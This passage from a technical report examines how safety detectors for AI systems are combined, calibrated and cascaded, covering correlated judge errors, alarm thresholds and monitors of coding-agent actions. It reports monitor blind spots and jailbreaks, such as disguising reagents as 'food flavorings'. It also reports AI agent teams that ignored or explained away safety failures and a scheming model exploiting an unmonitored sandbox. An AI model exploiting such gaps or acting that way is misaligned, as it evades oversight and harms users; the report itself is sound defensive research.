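Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors on 1,000 items had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges count as 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this number above about 2.6 (1/0.391).

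All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%). A simulated panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates was right about 94% of the time. On two related datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, but picking that judge in advance requires labelled data. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the real and simulated panels.

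Some of these errors may be reasonable answers, since the standard was the majority label of 100 people who often disagreed. But ambiguity can't explain most of the correlation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes.

Correlation between detectors greatly reduces recall at a low false-alarm rate. In the earlier example, where all five detectors have a signal of 2, averaging caught 92% of dangerous items. If the random variation in the five scores had a correlation of 0.391, the average would have a standard deviation of 0.72 instead of 0.45, and recall would fall to 38%.

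Using models from different companies doesn't solve the problem. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how more than 350 models answered multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies. Upgrading every judge on a panel may therefore make each one more accurate but their errors more alike.

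Asking one model several times helps even less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled repeated verdicts from the same judge on a set of difficult comparisons and found correlations between those verdicts of 0.66 to 0.97. At those levels, five verdicts are equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.37 independent ones. One small model's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one verdict to 48.2% with five.

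Having judges debate each other isn't a reliable remedy either. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had small language models mark answers to math, science and general questions. Majority votes among three of the best models improved accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points, and rounds of debate lowered it in every arrangement they tried.

None of these experiments measured recall on rare dangers. The number of effective votes reflects errors averaged over all items, so a panel with few effective votes may still contain one judge that detects a danger the others miss. The any-flag rule would act on that judge's verdict, which a majority vote would discard.

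### Adding a different kind of evidence

A detector that works from different information can add much more to an ensemble than another similar judge. Cunningham and colleagues compared several combinations for Constitutional Classifiers++. One of the detectors was a probe on the protected model, and the others were separate language models trained to classify the text of an exchange. For each pair, Cunningham and colleagues combined the logits as

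αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂

where α is the weight of the first detector. They tested every detector and every pair on the same attacks as in their probe experiments, again with thresholds that flagged 0.1% of WildChat. Averaging the probe with the smaller of two classifier sizes under comparison was not the team's choice. They paired it with the larger one, built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and this pair let through fewer attacks than either detector alone. Combining the two text classifiers brought only a modest improvement, even though that pair costs more to run.

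On the attack data, the probe's ranking of exchanges was less correlated with the text classifier's than the two text classifiers' rankings were with each other, which helps explain the gain. The team chose α using the test data, which would normally make the result look somewhat too good, but equal weights did almost as well, so the tuning can't account for much of the gain. In the final system, the probe has a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45, but the classifier runs only on exchanges that the probe has flagged.

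Averaging two detectors' scores helps more when the random variation in those scores is less correlated. Suppose a danger raises each detector's score by three standard deviations. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, either detector alone would catch 46% of such items. Their average would catch 50% if the correlation were 0.9, 65% if it were 0.5 and 88% if it were zero.

This success is consistent with the warnings about averaging. The probe and the classifier were trained on the same kinds of harmful exchanges and could detect many of the same attacks, so this case resembles the one in which all five detectors pick up a signal. Averaging would still halve the signal from an attack that only the probe or only the classifier could detect.

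The combination rule also limits how much a new kind of evidence can help. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven language models judge whether computer programs were correct, then replaced one judge's vote with the result of running the program on a fifth of its tests. Replacing one vote can change a majority decision only if the judges were split four to three. The judges split this way in 16.2% of cases. Replacing a randomly chosen judge's vote raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points in those cases and did not change it in the others.

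The number of effective votes hardly changed, so that measure would not have shown the improvement. Replacing a judge on the majority side worked better and raised overall accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%. But the test result alone was right 87.6% of the time, so the other votes were still lowering the panel's accuracy. The test had an advantage that a safety detector wouldn't have, because the full set of tests also defined which programs counted as correct. Even so, if only one of seven judges recognizes a danger, the other six will outvote that specialist under a majority rule.

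When an operator knows which detectors resemble each other, it makes sense to average scores within each group and take the maximum across groups. Suppose there are three probes, three text classifiers and three monitors that read activity logs, and a dangerous item raises the scores of one kind by 3 standard deviations without affecting the others. With independent noise and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, averaging all nine catches 46% of such items, taking the maximum of all nine catches 57%, and taking the maximum of the three group averages catches 96%. If errors within each group had a correlation of 0.5, the 96% would fall to about 61%, so the method depends on the detectors in a group making somewhat different mistakes. The outlier experiments didn't test this arrangement, because they assigned detectors to groups at random.

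### Ensembles of identical networks

Some ensembles combine networks that share a design and training data and differ only in random choices such as their starting weights. The evidence so far suggests that averaging the outputs of such networks does not hurt minority groups in the data. *FAIR-Ensemble* (2023) reports that in image classification, minority groups and the classes on which a single model did worst improved disproportionately as the number of networks grew.

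A later paper, *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (2024), found that ensembles often helped one group more than another, which could widen the gap between them. Accuracy still rose significantly for both groups in every task, and recall didn't fall significantly in any task. The two papers differ on whether ensembles make results more equal, but neither found that they made the disadvantaged group worse off.

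The worked example suggests a reason. Networks trained on the same data tend to learn the same signals and differ mainly in their random errors, which averaging reduces. A group with few training examples may have especially large random errors and so gain the most. Because the networks learn the same signals, they are also likely to share any blind spot that comes from the data, such as a danger missing from the training set. The groups in these papers were also groups of people or classes of images, which are usually far more common than the rarest dangers.

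### When agents divide the work

Combination rules treat each judge's verdict as fixed, but AI agents may work less carefully when others share the task. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine copies of the same model. In one experiment, they asked for a detector for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient, but meeting both goals was impossible. The instructions described a missed case as fatal. In each team, a project manager divided the work into eight parts, one for each of eight coders.

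With three of the five models tested, detectors built by teams had far lower recall than those built by a single agent. The drop was about 59 percentage points for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 36 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Claude Opus 4.6. With the other two models, which were less capable, it was about 1 and 5 points. Catching more cases meant treating more patients, so the drop may mostly reflect a different choice between safety and cost rather than a poorer ability to rank patients by risk.

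The agents' records suggest diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete detector, so some teams never found out how many patients it would miss. Teams that did find a problem more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as someone else's job.

The agents in this experiment built different parts of one system instead of judging the same item independently, so it didn't test voting. It is still relevant to panels whose members know about each other, because a judge that expects others to catch a danger may examine an item less closely. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably restore recall, even when reviewers had instructions to focus on safety. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole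 system and allowed to change any part of it.

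## Calibrating the scores and setting the threshold

After combining its detectors, an operator has one score for each item and must choose the threshold that triggers an alarm. It can set the threshold by weighing how harmful a false alarm is against how harmful a miss is, or it can decide how many false alarms to allow and catch as many harmful items as possible within that limit. The first method needs accurate probabilities, while the second needs only a good ranking and enough harmless items to estimate how often false alarms occur.

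### The cost rule

Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If an item has probability p of being dangerous, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and passing it has an expected cost of pM. Flagging is cheaper when pM > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, a common default. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, the threshold is 1/10,001, or about 0.0001.

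The default threshold can be too high even when both kinds of error are equally serious. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safety classifiers in Southeast Asian languages, the F1 scores of ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B peaked at thresholds of around 0.1.

A threshold of 0.0001 works only if the detector's probabilities are accurate near 0.0001, where data are thinnest. Someone who labels 100,000 items, each with a true probability of 0.0001, should expect to find 10 dangerous ones but could easily find 5 or 15 by chance, so even this much labeling gives only a rough estimate. If a detector mistakenly gives 0.00005 to items whose true probability is 0.001, the operator will pass them. Each pass avoids one likely false alarm, but its expected harm is 10 times that of a false alarm.

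### The alarm budget

In the Neyman-Pearson approach, the operator sets a maximum false-alarm rate, α, and maximizes recall within that limit. For a given detector, this means lowering the threshold until the detector flags a share α of harmless items. Anthropic's choice of thresholds that flag 0.1% of WildChat follows this pattern. The method doesn't require weighing misses against false alarms or converting scores to probabilities, because it uses only the order of the scores.

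A threshold set by a false-alarm budget also doesn't depend on the base rate. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) illustrates this with scores that follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. If harmless items average 0 and dangerous ones average 2, a 5% budget puts the threshold at 1.65, however common dangerous items are. The rule that minimizes total errors puts it at 1 when the two classes are equally common. When dangerous items are twice as common as harmless ones, that rule lowers the threshold to 0.65, and the false-alarm rate rises to 25.7%. In safety monitoring, dangerous items are rare, so the rule raises the threshold instead. With 1 dangerous item in 100,000, it would put the threshold at 6.8, and the detector would miss almost every dangerous item.

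An alarm budget suits an operator with a fixed number of reviewers, a poor estimate of the base rate, or scores that aren't reliable probabilities. The cost rule suits an operator who has reliable probabilities and can review more items when danger becomes more common. However, *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for rare classes, points out that the cost rule doesn't guarantee any limit on false alarms.

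An alarm budget implies a judgment about how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss. In the earlier example of 10 million exchanges, Detector B raises 300 more false alarms than Detector A for each extra case it catches. An operator whose budget rules out B is treating a miss as no worse than 300 false alarms, and may want to reconsider the budget if 300 seems too low.

### How much data a threshold needs

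If a threshold flags exactly 0.1% of a sample of harmless items, the true false-alarm rate will be above 0.1% about half the time. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) describes a stricter method, which keeps the chance of exceeding the budget below a chosen limit δ. It needs at least

n = ln δ / ln(1 − α)

harmless items that the developer didn't use in training. This is because n items all fall below the correct threshold by luck with probability (1 − α)^n. For a budget of 0.1% and 95% confidence, n is 2,995. With so few items the operator must use the highest harmless score as the threshold, which may be much stricter than necessary. With 100,000 items, the operator can let about 83 of them exceed the threshold.

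Limiting false alarms does not limit misses, as *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) notes. An operator can limit the miss rate instead, as *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) does for two image detectors. With misses limited to 5%, the false-alarm rate was between 1.2% and 3.0%. With a 1% limit, one scoring rule produced false alarms on about 20% of harmless images. This rule ignored small regions of the image, so the threshold had to fall almost to zero to catch fires that appeared only as a distant flame or a thin plume.

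This approach needs labelled examples of dangerous items. If we apply the formula above to dangerous items instead of harmless ones, we need at least 59 examples to guarantee a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence, and at least 299 for a miss rate below 1%. The examples must also resemble the dangerous items that the detector will screen, and nobody can guarantee that for new kinds of attack.

Some published thresholds rest on far less data. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tested safety classifiers that screened instructions for robots, and set their thresholds using 71 harmless instructions. Even a threshold set at the highest of the 71 scores guarantees only a false-alarm rate below about 4%. With thresholds that flagged one or two of the 71, robots carried out instructions that implied a danger, without an alarm, in 50% to 90% of test runs. Thresholds that flagged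 seven reduced this to between 13% and 62%.

Even a large sample can give the wrong threshold if it differs from real traffic. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), thresholds set to flag 1% of 10,000 WildChat prompts flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of prompts from another public collection of chatbot conversations. Flagging only 1% of the second collection required higher thresholds, which increased the number of harmful requests one monitor missed from 261 to 283 out of 344.

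The sample should also consist of whole items, such as complete task sequences. A monitor that checks each step of a task can raise a false alarm at any step, so *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false-alarm rate as the chance of at least one alarm during a safe sequence. If each of 100 steps had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, that rate would be 9.5%.

### Temperature scaling

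Before using the cost rule, a developer may need to correct the detector's probabilities. Temperature scaling divides each logit z by a constant T, which gives a new probability of

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

The developer chooses T to minimize the average log loss on held-out labelled items. A T above 1 moves every probability toward 0.5, which counters overconfidence. Suppose a detector gives some items a logit of 6, which is a probability of 99.8%, but only 73% of them are dangerous. Dividing by T = 6 lowers their logit to 1 and their probability to 73%.

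In a two-outcome detector, temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the items, so recall at a given alarm budget stays the same. It also keeps the sign of each logit, so every item stays on the same side of the 0.5 threshold. It can therefore greatly reduce the expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies) without changing any decisions at that threshold.

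Decisions at other fixed thresholds do change. An item with a logit of −12 has a probability of 0.000006, well below the cost rule's threshold of 0.0001. With T = 6, its probability rises to 12% and the detector flags it. If the developer fitted T on data that were half dangerous, they also need to correct the odds for the real base rate, as they would after undersampling. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the correction multiplies the odds by 0.00001, which puts the item far below the threshold again.

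After both corrections, the detector in this example flags an item only if its original logit is above 13.8. With T = 5, the cut-off would be 11.5. A test set of a few hundred items may contain hardly any scores in this range, so the choice of T depends almost entirely on items with less extreme scores. A low average calibration error is then weak evidence that the threshold is right.

Temperature scaling also can't restore distinctions that the scores have lost. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a safety classifier that gives only a label with one that reasons before its verdict. A single temperature reduced the label-only classifier's ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%. The reasoning classifier scored 99.8% of items at zero or one, which left almost no room to adjust the threshold. It kept only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% alarm budget.

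### Good calibration with many misses

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested calibration and errors together. The benchmark uses about 200 items from each of seven existing safety datasets, half of them harmful. Hu gave every general-purpose model the same instruction to either flag or pass each item. Hu treated the probability a model assigned to its chosen answer as its confidence, and used the common version of expected calibration error (ECE), which compares that confidence with accuracy.

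| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE | ECE on harmless items | ECE on harmful items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.168 | 0.264 | 0.073 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.195 | 0.139 | 0.250 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.197 | 0.322 | 0.085 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 | 0.063 | 0.310 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 | 0.730 | 0.030 |

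OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of these five ranked models but missed 54.1% of harmful items, while Gemma-2-9B had a higher ECE and missed 7.5%. OLMo was right on 67.8% of items, but it was less confident than the others, so its confidence was closer to its accuracy. Temperature scaling cut every model's ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing their miss rates.

The miss rates don't show which model ranks danger best, because the false-alarm rates differ so much. The balance between the two errors can even depend on the wording of the question. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" on a dataset of moral judgments, OLMo's miss rate fell from 80% to 2%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%.

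Hu also tested four models built for moderation, leaving out the moral judgments because they fall outside such models' purpose.

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 |
| Average of six general-purpose models | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 |

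The dedicated models raised fewer false alarms and were better calibrated, but two of them missed far more harmful content than the general-purpose models did on average. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, which explains many of its misses. WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because each was trained on data that overlapped with one of the datasets.

To choose between models, Hu adds up the expected cost per item, in units of one false alarm:

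(1 − b) × false-alarm rate + b × (M/F) × miss rate

where b is the base rate. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, with a miss costing 10,000 false alarms, OLMo would cost about 0.15 per item and Gemma about 0.28. A detector that never flags anything would cost only 0.10, so none of the five ranked models would be worth using at its default threshold. Detector B from the earlier example would cost 0.011.

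False-alarm rates in real use would probably be lower than these, because some of Hu's harmless items are designed to resemble harmful ones. The benchmark also has only about 700 harmless items, too few to measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1% precisely. The ranked models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of the best current models, but the difference between calibration and recall doesn't depend on a model's size or age.

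### Calibration by class and subgroup

In Hu's results, each model looks badly calibrated on the class it usually gets wrong. Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged 84.8% of harmless items, had an ECE of 0.730 on harmless items and 0.030 on harmful ones. Per-class ECE mainly shows which way a model errs, because even a perfectly calibrated detector can do badly on it. Suppose a detector gives each of 100 items a 10% probability of being dangerous, and 10 of them are. It is perfectly calibrated overall, but it is 90% confident in the wrong answer for all 10 dangerous items, so its ECE on that class is 0.9.

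Checking calibration separately for each language, topic or type of attack is more useful than checking it only overall. Suppose a detector gives 10,000 messages a probability of 0.001, and 10 of them are dangerous. English accounts for 9,000 of the messages and one of the dangerous ones, while another language accounts for the other 1,000 messages and nine dangerous ones. The detector is well calibrated overall, but the true rate is about 0.0001 in English and 0.009 in the other language. With a cost-based threshold of 0.002, the operator would pass all 10,000 messages, although it should flag all 1,000 in the second language.

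Real detectors vary this much. OLMo's ECE was 0.039 on one of Hu's datasets and 0.446 on another. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports similar variation in tests of nine safety classifiers on 12 datasets. On a set of prompts that included jailbreaks, WildGuard had an F1 score of 0.928 but an ECE of 0.349. Llama Guard 2's ECE was 0.058 on replies from one chatbot and 0.394 on replies from another, so an operator who changes the chatbot may need to recalibrate the detector.

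An operator could fit a separate temperature or threshold for each group. Unlike a single temperature, separate ones can change the order of items from different groups, so they can improve overall recall as well as calibration. But each group then needs its own data. By the earlier formula, guaranteeing a 0.1% budget for each of 20 languages would take at least 59,900 harmless items.

One group can have much lower recall than others even when false-alarm rates are equal. *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity* (2023) combines a limit on one type of error with equal opportunity, a fairness condition that normally requires similar recall across groups. Checking that condition requires known positives from every group, which are scarce when the danger is rare. Hu's benchmark has no breakdown by dialect or social group, so we can't tell from it whether its models meet such a condition.

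### How the weights decide the winner

Developers can also express their priorities as weights on error rates. For their Gemini detectors, Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic at 50 and misses at 5. They weighted false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks at 2, because they considered occasional mistakes on those questions acceptable.

The team chose thresholds on data that contained only ordinary prompts and short attacks, so each threshold minimized 50 times the false-alarm rate plus 5 times the miss rate. When the base rate b is tiny, these weights give the same threshold as minimizing expected errors with each miss counted as 0.1/b false alarms. A miss therefore counts as 10,000 false alarms at a base rate of 1 in 100,000, but only 100 at 1 in 1,000.

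Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, had the lowest weighted error on the test data, at 2.04%. But it missed 20.65% of automated red-teaming prompts, in which another model had hidden an attack inside a story. The team had earlier given misses a weight of 1, and published those results too.

| Detector | Weighted error, misses weighted 5 | Red-teaming prompts missed | Weighted error, misses weighted 1 | Red-teaming prompts missed |
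|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% (1st) | 20.65% | 1.32% (8th) | 20.65% |
| Selected rolling-window probe | 2.64% (6th) | 42.46% | 0.88% (2nd) | 69.61% |
| Larger rolling-window probe | 2.74% (7th) | 50.58% | 0.87% (1st) | 69.84% |

Flash gives a verdict without an adjustable threshold, so it made the same decisions under both sets of weights. It fell from first place to eighth because false alarms counted for more relative to misses. The probes' thresholds rose, so they raised fewer false alarms and missed more attacks. With misses weighted 1, the winning detector missed more than two thirds of the red-teaming prompts. The team changed the weight because the miss rates were so high.

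The weighted errors are best used to compare detectors scored with the same weights, so a fall from 2.64% to 0.88% with different weights doesn't mean that a probe improved. Inserting the published error rates into the printed formula also doesn't reproduce the published totals.

### Meta's higher threshold for removing posts

In January 2025 Meta announced that its filters would need much higher confidence before removing content. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called this "a trade-off" (quoted in Truth on the Market, 2025). According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company raised the thresholds of its automated systems, sometimes required several layers of review, and turned off systems that made too many mistakes. It kept searching for illegal and severe violations but relied more on user reports for milder ones. This fits the cost rule, which sets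 a lower threshold where a miss does more harm.

Meta estimated that 10% to 20% of its removals in December 2024 were mistakes. In the United States, the number of mistakes halved by the end of March 2025, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the total reduction at more than 75%. Part of this reduction may be due to fewer removals, since Meta also acted on less content in many policy areas. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports worldwide precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram for that quarter. By mid-2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

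Meta tracks what its systems miss by reporting prevalence, the estimated share of all content views that were views of violating content. Prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation. The clearest exception was violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Period | Prevalence on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
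| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers labelled samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The last two rows come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta also attributed an increase in violent content in the second quarter of 2025 to its efforts to reduce mistakes, and responded with new enforcement guidance. The size of that effect is unclear, because Meta changed its thresholds, review process and labelling over the same period. SMEX, a digital rights group, argues that Meta's rule changes also affected what counted as a violation, so the stable figures for other content may not reflect what users saw.

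Neither of Meta's measures, precision and prevalence, gives recall. Meta estimates precision from posts it acted on, which excludes everything it missed (Meta, *Precision*, 2025). Prevalence includes missed posts, but it depends on how many people view them. For very rare violations, samples contain so few examples that Meta can give only an upper limit (Meta, *Prevalence*, 2025). With an upper limit of 0.04% for terrorist propaganda, for example, true prevalence could double from 0.01% to 0.02% and still be below the limit.

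A better detector can reduce both misses and false alarms, which moving a threshold can't do. In early tests described in Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), newer AI systems caught more than twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as human reviewers and reduced the rate of mistakes by over 60%.

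## Adding a second stage of checking

More accurate detectors usually cost more to run, and using one on every item can make a service much more expensive. A cascade limits this expense by using a cheaper first stage to score everything and escalate suspicious items to a slower, more accurate check by a larger model or a person. Because a first-stage flag only triggers the second check, the operator can set the threshold much lower than if every flag blocked a reply.

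### What the second stage can't recover

In the earlier example of 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them dangerous, suppose the first stage catches 95% of the dangerous exchanges and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. On its own, it would refuse about 500,000 harmless exchanges a day. In a cascade, those exchanges go to the second stage along with 95 dangerous ones. If the second stage catches 90% of the dangerous exchanges it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, overall recall is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, and false alarms fall to about 5,000 a day, or 0.05% of all harmless exchanges.

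Five dangers never reach the second stage, so even a perfect second stage could raise recall only to 95%. Each further stage multiplies recall by the fraction it catches of the dangers that reach it. If human reviewers then recognized 90% of the dangers sent to them, recall would fall to 77%.

The limit can be much lower for a rare kind of danger. If the 100 dangerous exchanges are again 95 fraud requests and 5 toxin requests, a first stage that catches 93 fraud requests and 2 toxin requests still has 95% recall, but the cascade can catch at most 40% of the toxin requests.

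A cascade of this kind flags an item only if both stages do, so, like any rule that requires agreement, it misses every dangerous item that either stage misses. If 90% is the second stage's recall on all dangerous items, not just those it receives, the cascade's recall could be anywhere from 85% to 90%. It reaches 90% when the second stage would also miss everything the first stage misses. A cascade therefore loses less recall when its stages miss the same items, whereas an any-flag ensemble benefits when its detectors miss different ones.

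### The cascade in Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues started from their own version of Anthropic's previous defense, which used one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Attackers got past it by making the prompt and the reply each look harmless, for instance by having the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings". The first improvement was an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then reads the reply together with the prompt as the model writes. It needed 50% more compute than the previous two classifiers.

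To reduce compute, the team put a classifier that used about a third as much compute in front of a newer exchange classifier. They set the first classifier's threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming, in which people try to break the system. About 10% of traffic went on to the second stage, so average compute was about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of what running the second stage on everything would have used. The first stage accounted for 77% of that, so the obvious next step was to reduce its compute.

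The production version uses a probe as its first stage, which adds almost no computation because it reuses activations the protected model has already produced. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system refused 0.05%, so fewer than 1 in 100 escalated exchanges ended in a refusal. The probe's score also counts toward the final decision, so a high enough score can outweigh an uncertain result from the second stage.

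| System | Compute, relative to previous system | Traffic refused in first week of use | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Production version | 3.5% | Measured differently | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 |

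The production version's refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month-long background trial on a different model's traffic, so it doesn't show whether this version refuses more or less than the others. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls this rate an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, a figure taken from an earlier paper. The team's own version of the original system refused only 0.073%.

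A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testing found so few that the differences between the systems' rates are uncertain. At the previous system's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade had nearly equal rates, but the cascade's true rate could be twice as high and the difference might not show up in the test.

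The team also changed the test before running it on the cascade, replacing four of the eight questions and raising the top reward. Expert attackers outside the reward program later found universal jailbreaks (single strategies that work on most questions) for the two-stage cascade, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The evidence for the savings in compute is much stronger than the evidence that robustness improved at each step.

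### Which items to escalate

The Gemini cascade built by Kramár and colleagues applies two thresholds to a probe's score. It passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash handled about 8% of cases, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. Another setting had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

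Beyond some point, sending more prompts to Flash increased the error, presumably because the probe was more often right on prompts where it was confident. The error bars were wide and mostly overlapped, so the experiment doesn't show that the cascade is more accurate than Flash. The team also chose the best settings using the test data, though they considered this a minor problem because they varied only one quantity.

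Escalating only uncertain items is efficient, because a second check is most likely to change those decisions. But it misses dangerous items that the first stage scores as very unlikely to be dangerous. Suppose the first stage scores 100 dangerous exchanges and 10 million harmless ones. It assigns a probability of danger above 0.7 to 50 dangerous and 1,000 harmless exchanges, between 0.3 and 0.7 to 20 dangerous and 4,000 harmless, between 0.01 and 0.3 to 20 dangerous and 495,000 harmless, and below 0.01 to 10 dangerous and 9.5 million harmless. Suppose also that the second stage catches 90% of the dangerous exchanges it receives and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

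| Escalation rule | Second-stage checks | Dangers caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate 0.3 to 0.7, flag anything higher | about 4,000 | 68 | about 1,000 |
| Escalate everything above 0.01 | about 500,000 | 81 | about 500 |

The second rule catches more dangers with fewer false alarms, but it needs about 125 times as many checks. Most of its advantage comes from the lower threshold, not from rechecking the highest scores. If the operator instead flagged everything above 0.7 immediately and escalated everything from 0.01 to 0.7, the cascade would catch 86 dangers with about 1,500 false alarms. All these rules miss the 10 dangers that score below 0.01.

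A detector that performs poorly alone can still work well as the first stage of a cascade. The Gemini probe with a hard maximum flagged almost half of the long harmless prompts, but it missed only 3.9% of the automated red-teaming prompts and 2.7% of the escalating conversations, far fewer than the selected probe. In a cascade, its false alarms would only trigger a second check, although long prompts also take the most compute to recheck. However, Flash missed about a fifth of the red-teaming prompts, so a cascade that relied on Flash's classifications would miss at least that many.

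### Checking the actions of coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a two-stage classifier replaces the user's approval of risky actions. The first stage immediately outputs yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same record before deciding. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for both stages.

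| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Real dangerous actions missed (52) | Synthetic data theft missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but also let through about 11% of the real dangers that the first stage had caught. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the dangerous action but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" some code doesn't authorize overwriting its history.

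After Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the system, Anthropic gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that this lowered the miss rate on Apollo's attacks from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Apollo had kept secret from Anthropic, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

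*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where actions run without review. A separate agent reviewed the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

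On synthetic tests, the reviewing agent caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of attempts to hijack the agent it reviews to steal data or run malicious code. But Trębacz and colleagues warn that a scheming model could cause harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewing agent never checks its actions. The sandbox boundary acts as the first stage of a cascade. Claude Code has a similar limit, because file reads and edits inside the user's project skip its classifier.

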